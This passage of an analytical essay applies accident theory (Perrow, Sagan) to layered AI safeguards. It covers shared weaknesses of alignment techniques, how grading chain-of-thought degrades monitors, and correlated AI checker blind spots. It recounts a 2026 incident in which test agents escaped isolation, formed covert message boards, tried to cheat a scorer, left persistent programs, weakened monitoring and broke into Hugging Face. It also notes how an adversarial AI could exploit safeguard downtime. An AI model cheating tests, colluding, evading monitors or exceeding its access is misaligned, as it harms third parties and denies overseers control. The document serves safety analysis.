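One is common-cause failure, which he calls common-mode error. An extra engine does not always make an aircraft safer, because it can explode and destroy the aircraft, although Perrow once wrote that two engines are better than one and four better than two. Downer imagines engines that each fail on 1 flight in 10, with 1 in 10 of those failures being an explosion. If an aircraft can fly on any one engine, it is then lost on 10 per cent of flights with one engine, 2.8 per cent with two, 3.0 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with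 four. Boeing used the same kind of analysis, with far better engines, to argue that two were safer than more for its 777.

A guard who helps the attackers is like an engine that explodes. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. They also describe the 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, by two of her own guards. After death threats, officials had sent extra security staff to her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. One of the killers was newly added, but the other was a favourite who had protected her for years, so the extra staff were at most part of the problem.

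Sagan's second reason is shirking, when people do less because they think somebody else is watching. Nidal Hasan, an army major, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. A counter-terrorism task force had already obtained his emails to a suspected terrorist, but its San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed apparently because switches had been installed upside down, a fault that more than 100 reviewers missed. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking explains this too, though the reviewers may equally have shared a blind spot.

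Shirking has to be severe to cancel out a second safeguard completely. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 1 fault in 100. If a second reviewer joins and both become so careless that each misses 1 in 10, together they miss 1 in 100, the same as the first reviewer alone, provided their mistakes are independent. Each has to become ten times worse to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. The shirking at Fort Hood went further, since neither office was watching at all.

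The third reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, although the cold made both rings less resilient.

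The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decision differently. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she argues that NASA gradually came to accept the problem because the shuttle kept coming back, which made earlier repairs seem to work. Both explanations can be true, and Sagan's has direct evidence. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes the final agreement to launch from NASA's internal report, and the second ring is one of the two grounds it lists.

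Norman adds that conscientious workers will get round a safeguard that stops them doing their jobs. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian institute where anyone going to or from a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the American monitor, so the staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, and every insider knew that Thursday was the day to choose for a theft.

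### A safety device is also a new part

Perrow's point that safety features add complexity of their own applies even if everyone stays careful. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core. Backups also need a mechanism to detect a failure and switch over. Backing up that mechanism requires another mechanism to manage the new backup, so the system always ends up depending on a single part that has no backup.

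New parts can also make the people around them less vigilant. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and set off several detectors. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Nobody investigated until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. Guards inside heard the hammering but assumed it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn. A safeguard added to improve detection had helped cause the kind of failure Harold Brown feared after NORAD's false alerts.

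### The case for more layers

These cases show that extra safeguards can backfire, but not that they usually do. To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a guard is 75 per cent effective alone and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. On those numbers, the chance that at least one guard succeeds peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on how strong the effect is. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the chance reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the multiplier is 0.95, the chance soon gets close to 100 per cent and stays there for any force of realistic size.

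Having more guards can also help against insiders. A single traitor is a serious problem for five guards facing three attackers, but probably not for twenty. A larger force can require two people for every critical task, though a common cause can still make both fail. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two Northern Bank managers in Northern Ireland who had to open the vault together, and stole £26 million.

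In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Only infiltration by insiders made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking on its own wasted guards, but it also made infiltration worse because managers hired more people to compensate. Security fell because managers had more guards than they could supervise, and expanding supervision along with the force prevented the decline. The finding on shirking is limited because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards never drop below 55 per cent of their normal effectiveness, which rules out the collapse in Sagan's example.

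Without layers, a defence relies on a single safeguard, and single safeguards are often poor. Bunn and Sagan cite a test of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, which found that people could defeat every type without detection, in about five minutes on average. They recommend genuine defence in depth, so Sagan's warning is not an argument against using several layers.

Designers can also make it less likely that one cause will defeat several safeguards. They can vary the designs or have separate teams build them. Better still, the safeguards can rely on different information, as when an aircraft measures its height by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer reports that experiments have found varied designs safer than identical copies, but less safe than they would be if they were fully independent. Teams with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs, which is also a worry for AI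 alignment techniques. The teams may share the same idea of what is normal. If they all build engines to survive 4-pound birds, a 20-pound swan will threaten every engine.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses one system to run its ATLAS detector day to day and a separate safety system that can override it and shut equipment down. But otherwise separate safeguards can still all be too weak if their designers planned for the same wrong worst case. In 2008, an electrical fault in CERN's main accelerator released helium into the tunnel at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

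Testing can reveal shared weaknesses, but only if nobody rigs the tests. Bunn proposed using mock attacks, run by people independent of the guards, to decide how many guards a site needs. Y-12 already held such exercises, and until 2003 its guards scored "outstanding" and their company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Managers had been telling the guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings would be targeted and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot.

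### When one more layer is worth adding

A new safeguard prevents some of the cases in which all the existing ones would have failed separately, and it may add new ways for everything to fail together. Let P be the chance that the existing safeguards all fail separately, q the chance that the new one fails as well, and d the extra chance of a common failure that it brings. If the old safeguards work as well as before, the new one helps when, approximately,

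d < P × (1 − q).

If safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, a second one is worth adding unless it introduces a common failure with a probability of about 1 in 100 or more. For a third, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each further layer, because the existing layers leave less to catch. So adding a second safeguard is usually a good idea, but adding a sixth may not be.

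The people involved also have to stay careful. If developers respond to a new safeguard by running twice as many dangerous experiments, the safeguard has to more than halve the chance that each one ends badly to reduce the overall risk. A new alarm also does little good if nobody has time to respond to it.

For a rare emergency, d is usually too small to measure, so whether to add a third or fourth layer depends heavily on judgement. The formula also treats a common cause as random, but an intelligent attacker can look for one.

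## Do alignment and oversight measures fail together?

Several AI companies say they rely on defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind has cited it in its plans against misuse. How much protection layered safeguards give depends on whether they share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among alignment measures and knew of no earlier study devoted to the question. In their illustration, ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail at once 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they share every weakness.

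### Seven techniques and seven failure conditions

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques that researchers have proposed for making highly capable AI safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI system does the judging, guided by principles that people have written down.
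- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up doing better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and developers reward the winner.
- Iterated Amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
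- Representation Engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

They then asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- High safety tax: the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers choose not to use it.
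- Extreme or sudden progress: AI systems become far more capable than people, or improve in large jumps.
- Early deception: early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against their developers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
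- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere.

The table gives their judgements. "Yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation Engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated Amplification |
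|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme or sudden progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hard evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
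| Dangerous generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Cost is the easiest thing to judge. RLHF and RLAIF make models more useful as well as safer, so companies would pay for them anyway. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses ordinary training methods, and Representation Engineering is cheap. Debate is borderline because it needs several rounds of argument and a human judge, although another AI system might replace the judge. Iterated Amplification needs a person to break up every task, and a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future.

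Very capable AI is a problem for any technique that relies on someone judging its work, because people cannot give accurate feedback on answers far beyond their own understanding. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation can use one generation of AI to supervise the next, but a big enough jump in ability would make the newer AI too advanced for its supervisor to judge. Debate should, up to a point, let a judge assess stronger debaters. Dung and Mai doubt that a gorilla could judge a debate between humans in any format, and people might be in a similar position with AI. Dung and Mai expect Representation Engineering to work at any level of ability, because it works on a model's internal activity. In Iterated Amplification, the person who divides up the tasks largely controls what the system learns. A Scientist AI is harder to assess, because goals might emerge in it unplanned, and even a chatbot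 without goals could be dangerous if it were superintelligent.

A deceptive model could behave as its developers want during RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong training to avoid being changed. It might also evade Representation Engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Debate avoids this problem in theory, because proofs show that honest strategies can win under idealised assumptions, so an opponent should be able to expose a deceiver. A Scientist AI would also avoid it, because it would have no goals to hide.

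Collusion is impossible in RLHF, where only people give the feedback and no small group of them has much influence. It is a clear danger in Debate, because the two debaters might work together against the judge. In RLAIF, the model in training might collude with the model that rates it.

Experimenters have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai see no reason why similar training methods would prevent it. They think Representation Engineering could prevent it, because other researchers have traced it to internal patterns resembling "evil" characters. Scientist AI and Iterated Amplification would skip the stage of training that seems to produce those patterns.

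### Which techniques complement each other?

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, and they share five of the seven conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs only in being safe from collusion. The three overlap because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of data, and they all depend on somebody being able to recognise good work. A developer who combines them has three layers, but each of the five shared conditions could be a common cause in the earlier formula.

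Debate and Representation Engineering complement each other much better. Representation Engineering covers four of Debate's five weaknesses, and Debate covers Representation Engineering's weakness to early deception. The only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them. It is unclear whether this would work, since nobody they knew of had built Debate into a leading model. Debate also assumes that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas current models learn most of their abilities first.

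This pair also calls for caution because the table covers one condition at a time, and the conditions can affect one another. Suppose a model becomes deceptive early in training and then debates a copy of itself. Representation Engineering may already have failed by then. Debate should expose the deception because each debater gains by exposing the other, but two copies with the same hidden aim have a reason to protect each other. Early deception therefore makes collusion more likely, and together they could defeat both techniques.

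The table and the text also disagree in places. In the table, Iterated Amplification is safe from early deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that the AI systems working on its subtasks may be prone to both, which would give it four weaknesses rather than two. This mismatch appears in both the October 2025 preprint and the published version. Elsewhere they count Iterated Amplification among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, but name only Debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. They mark the effect of extreme progress on Scientist AI as unclear in the table, but describe it as a definite weakness in the text. These discrepancies don't change the result for the three cheap techniques.

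More importantly, these judgements are theoretical. Dung and Mai did not measure how often any technique fails, and they call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Two techniques that share a failure condition may not always fail together when it occurs, because the condition only gives each some chance of failing. There is a little experimental evidence of joint failure. Hubinger and colleagues, whom Dung and Mai cite, gave a model a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. The tendency remained after training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour), even when these were combined.

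### What does an intelligent adversary change?

The analysis treats the seven conditions as facts about the world that may or may not hold, but a hostile AI could bring some of them about. It could pretend to be aligned during training and later persuade another system to cooperate with it, so that safeguards with unrelated weaknesses fail together. A low correlation between their failures in ordinary circumstances is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards would hold against an attack.

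If two safeguards are each out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are out of action for about 53 minutes a year. An unrelated accident is unlikely to happen in those minutes, but an AI that could tell when they occurred could wait for them to act. The independence of the safeguards therefore helps much less against such an AI than against accidents, unless the defenders can hide which safeguards are working.

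Much of the analysis survives this objection. An adversary can defeat several techniques with one trick if they share a weakness, so the overlap among the cheap techniques is at least as worrying as before. If the techniques have different weaknesses, the adversary has to exploit each one without being noticed, and every additional step is another chance for its plan to go wrong. Combining techniques with different weaknesses therefore still helps, although it doesn't justify multiplying their failure probabilities together.

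The objection is also stronger for oversight measures than for alignment measures. Developers apply alignment measures mostly during training, and if the measures work, there is no hostile AI to attack them. A model can exploit their weaknesses only if it becomes deceptive before training ends. Oversight measures have to work on a model that may already be hostile. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and safety testing, so their results do not show how often oversight fails along with alignment, although the two can affect each other directly.

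### Training a model on what a monitor reports

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Developers can have another program read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes this kind of monitoring as effective, both during training and after release, but warns that it could be fragile. The danger arises when developers also use the written reasoning to decide how much to reward the model:

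1. The monitor flags passages in which the model plans to cheat on a task.
2. Developers lower the reward for such passages, to discourage cheating.
3. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and both earn the same reward.
4. The monitor flags fewer passages either way, which looks like progress.

In the bad case, an attempt to improve alignment has damaged oversight. The developers would normally depend on the monitor to reveal the problem, but it has become unreliable while its reports look better. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. The monitor resembles the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which reassured the operators because it did not measure what they thought it did.

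OpenAI had found that models could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts in this way, so it made a rule against grading the written reasoning during training. A new automated check later revealed that it had accidentally broken this rule in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make monitoring worse.

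The incident is evidence for both sides. A safety rule failed unnoticed in the training of several products. But the mistake does not seem to have done much harm, and an additional safeguard eventually caught it, so the system had some slack.

The same interaction could weaken Representation Engineering. Dung and Mai worry that training a model against internal signs of deception may produce one that deceives more skilfully. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor entirely out of training, but then they give up information that might have improved the model. Even then, the same problem can arise gradually if they keep retraining a model until the monitor no longer flags it, because this may select for models whose deception the monitor cannot detect.

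### AI systems that check one another's work

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly monitor other models' actions or reasoning. Similar arrangements are spreading in software development, where one model may write a program, another defend it and a third test it for weaknesses. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that these models may share blind spots because they come from similar training data, model families and methods. If an unusual flaw looks normal to the model that wrote the program, the model testing it may miss the flaw too.

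Ghanem makes this precise with an older model of how separately written programs fail. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder leaves a certain kind of flaw in task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it if it is there. If nothing else links their mistakes on a given task, the average chance that a flaw gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E means the average over all tasks. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the builder and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. If the covariance is zero, multiplying their average failure rates gives the rate at which both fail.

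Suppose that one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks the builder leaves a flaw half the time and the checker misses half the flaws, while on easy tasks both rates are 5 per cent. Both rates average 9.5 per cent across all tasks, so if the failures were independent, flaws would escape in about 0.9 per cent of tasks. They actually escape in 2.7 per cent, three times as many, because both kinds of failure cluster in the hard tasks. Adding a second checker that struggles on the same tasks would cut this only to about 1.3 per cent, whereas an independent one with the same average rate would cut it to below 0.3 per cent.

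This effect can appear even when the builder and the checker have had no contact. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem expects the effect to be stronger among related AI models, and some evidence supports this. One analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models found that at least 62 per cent had security flaws, and that the models made broadly the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. But nobody has measured whether builders, defenders and testers all fail together, and Ghanem presents the idea that they do as a hypothesis.

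AI checkers can also be very good. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software, with no human help. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. This is strong evidence that such tools help defenders, but it doesn't show whether a checker shares the builder's blind spots. In the example above, the checker would miss fewer than 10 per cent of flaws planted evenly across all tasks, but about 29 per cent of the builder's own, so testing it only on planted flaws would not reveal the difference. Ghanem proposes measuring independence by the ratio of those two rates.

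Buying the checker from another company may help less than it seems, because companies often train on much of the same public data. Ghanem puts more faith in tools that work differently, such as programs that apply fixed rules or mathematical proofs that code matches its specification. These tools can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover. But they are less useful for alignment, because someone first has to define safe behaviour. Dung and Mai point out that a formal definition may be too narrow and allow some catastrophes.

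People could provide a more independent check if they form their own opinion first. Someone who reads the AI's verdict before looking at the evidence may adopt its mistakes. Ghanem also thinks people should keep the authority to decide what a system ought to do and to stop it in an emergency, because every automatic check inside the process might be compromised.

### The organisations behind the safeguards

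All these measures can fail together, even if they work in different ways, because the same company usually chooses, pays for and tests them. One deadline or bad management decision can therefore weaken them all. For example, a high safety tax may lead a company to reject several techniques at once.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are likely to drift towards such failures even if everyone means well. Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how, before the *Challenger* disaster, people at NASA came to accept a known problem because nothing terrible had happened yet. Four mechanisms encourage it: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers' gradual loss of independence.

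The clearest example of weakened oversight in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus without designing a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on an old model and added software to compensate for the changed handling. During development it gave the software more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the regulator's safety work, and managers at the regulator had overruled engineers who raised concerns. According to the paper, past success also played a part, as Boeing had cited the software's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important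 ways.

Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms in AI development. Companies race to release models, and each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Safety researchers may be unable to influence launch decisions. Companies also largely define, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations.

However, the argument rests on an analogy with three famous disasters. As its authors acknowledge, such cases show how drift can lead to catastrophe but not how often it does. The evidence from AI companies is also ambiguous, because a company that revises its safety policy may be drifting or may be learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety information or moves by competitors, but nobody has yet done this systematically. Outsiders have little evidence besides these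 revisions, because audits of how AI companies organise their safety work were still uncommon in mid-2026.

A company that drifts in this way can keep every safeguard in place, run all the required tests, and still approve a dangerous model because it has gradually changed its idea of an acceptable result. Another test will not help much if the same managers, under the same pressure, decide what counts as passing. Barkett and colleagues recommend a safety team that can delay a release and cannot be overruled by those managers, and outside evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the company.

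### Accident, neglect or evasion?

AI safeguards can fail in at least three ways: by accident, when something goes wrong that nobody foresaw or intended; through neglect, when people leave a known weakness unrepaired; and through deliberate evasion, when the AI defeats the safeguard. Perrow's theory covers only accidents, and only those that arise from several interacting failures. From what OpenAI has reported, its accidental grading looks more like a single mistake that a later check caught.

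Much of what this research describes is neglect, or would be if it led to harm. Dung and Mai published their seven conditions in advance, so a company that relied on RLHF to control a superhuman system could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. Kroll and colleagues argue that before earlier disasters, including Three Mile Island and *Challenger*, people knew about the dangers but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the common view that these disasters were freak accidents. Perrow would not go as far, since he regarded Three Mile Island as a normal accident, but neither view gives much reason to rely on a neglected safeguard.

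Neglect can disable a defence without a normal accident, as it did at Dhahran, and so can evasion. Humans could therefore be worse off even if accidents damaged an AI's plan as much as the defences against it. People can repair the weaknesses they have neglected, but evasion depends heavily on the AI's abilities, so a defence that works against today's models may not work against their successors.

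One kind of failure can lead to another. Developers who accidentally train a model to hide its reasoning may later face evasion, and neglect can leave the gap that makes evasion possible. It can also be hard to tell which kind has occurred. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet, so nobody can say with confidence whether this was accident or evasion. Such questions may become harder to answer. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported (Taylor and colleagues) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

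## What did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show about accidents on both sides?

The fullest record of accidents on both sides of an AI attack comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and intended each of them to work alone and without internet access. They got past that isolation, began working together, and attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how to cheat on the test.

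Accidents troubled both the attackers and the defenders, as the symmetry claim implies. But the effects did not cancel out in this case, because the agents' mistakes did not stop the intrusion, while the humans' mistakes helped it to happen and delayed its discovery.

The evidence about the agents comes mainly from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The evidence about the humans comes mostly from OpenAI itself, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

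| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves the first note asking other agents for help | |
| 26 May | Some reach the internet | At about this time, a team at OpenAI notices the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gain administrator access to a shared internal service | Responders trace an alert to the agents but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Their traffic crashes the service | Staff rebuild it and restart the tests |
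| 8 July | They set up new message boards | |
| 10–11 July | They find Hugging Face credentials and break in | |
| 12 July | All the main coordinators stop running, but others continue | |
| 13 July | They lose access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | They gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI gets an alert, finds the link to Hugging Face and makes it public |

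### Six weeks of warnings

In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. One agent needed a file for its task but could not reach it, so it left a note on a shared internal service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board. The team at OpenAI noticed this in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

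The team's observation did not reach the people who handled the trouble in July. Another missed chance came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and correctly worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they knew about and built a replacement. This also cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant that the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

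The repair fixed the faults in the service that the responders understood, but it did not change the models' habit of looking for other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool. It later found that some had learned during training to improvise their own channels when they lacked the tool, and that training had reinforced this. Nobody rebuilding a crashed service would have had much reason to look for such a habit. The warnings from May and June might have given the responders a reason, much as the Davis-Besse memo might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

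OpenAI also had monitors that read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It left many of its products' protections out of the tests too, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, the usual ChatGPT instructions and software made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

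OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for and had expanded its monitoring. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood what they were seeing, yet the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

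### Was it a normal accident?

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. This is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, since none of these would have been very dangerous alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises cannot be solved by the intended method. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI wants its models to be persistent and cooperative. Even the shared service was partly a safety measure, because it let agents install software without contacting the internet directly.

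However, "rare" may be too generous. OpenAI researchers told the outside investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same. The first board could count as a normal accident. By July, though, people at OpenAI had seen the problem at least twice, so the later failures look more like neglect. The distinction is not sharp, because similar incidents also preceded Three Mile Island, and Perrow still called it a normal accident.

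### What went wrong for the agents?

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

The agents' biggest mistake was about how the test was scored. In each exercise, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any exercise without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could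 have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find material showing how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI concluded that the effort did not improve their scores.

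This was a common-cause failure on the attackers' side. The agents ran on the same few models and relied on the same paper, and newcomers picked up the mistaken belief from the board. The agents could not easily correct it through experience, because each one stopped running once it submitted an answer and could not tell the others that the simple method worked. Some tried to get round this by leaving behind small programs that would report on the scorer after they had gone. Several of the first reports were false alarms, set off by agents testing their own programs, and those agents had to apologise on the board.

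The agents also interfered with one another's work. One of the main coordinators complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and nobody wrote to the first one. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's programs blocked a queue that others needed, and it ignored their requests to pause. Another agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it heard none.

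Some of the agents' safeguards failed in familiar ways. On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. In response, agents cryptographically signed important messages so readers could confirm who had sent them. At least one agent later acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

Other mistakes shut down the agents that made them. On 9 July one agent volunteered to test whether it could force its own computing environment to restart, and it never came back. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test. That evening an agent called for a halt to a different experiment because its volunteers had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period over the surrounding 16 hours. Agents also developed theories about when restarts would happen and made confident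 predictions, but two large waves of restarts around midnight on 11 July took them by surprise.

The worst loss came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Nobody outside OpenAI has established why. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline.

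### Why didn't these mistakes stop the intrusion?

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the exercises, and hundreds of those on the board were looking for a way to make progress at the same time. Only a few needed to succeed. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and immediately posted them. Early the next day, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data. Another agent did the same and shared the instructions, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon, an agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

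Failures did little harm to the group, even when they were fatal to an agent. An agent that crashed lost its own exercise, but the others carried on and often learned from the crash. They even recruited agents to run dangerous experiments, choosing ones with little time left and sometimes arguing that these had no chance of passing anyway. In Perrow's terms, the group was complex but loosely coupled, so it could retry failed steps, which makes a long plan much more likely to succeed.

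The board also preserved what each agent had discovered. The agent that started the board was running low on its computing budget when another agent arrived with the same exercise and far more budget, so it handed over its notes. The successor later directed much of the work. When the coordinators of the attack disappeared on 12 July, the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and the shared tools. According to OpenAI's timeline, they entered Hugging Face's private network late that evening and copied its source code early the next day. There was much less activity by then, so losing the coordinators probably did slow the attack.

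The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer helped cause the intrusion. Agents that understood the test would have submitted their flags and had much less reason to target Hugging Face. An AI can be wrong about why it needs something and still be very good at getting it. Such a mistake doesn't protect anyone in the AI's way, although the complexity argument counts an AI's flaws among the things that would spoil its plan.

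The case supports the complexity argument better if success means fooling the scorer. That project was long and difficult, and it had not succeeded by 13 July. For example, agents built altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and stored them where the test might pick them up, but never got the test to use them. They also failed to erase earlier entries from their own records. The break-in was a shorter task with many possible routes, and it succeeded. An AI takeover might have more in common with the attempt to fool the scorer. But even when a plan fails, the parts that worked can harm its victims, as the break-in harmed Hugging Face.

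### Why did the humans take so long?

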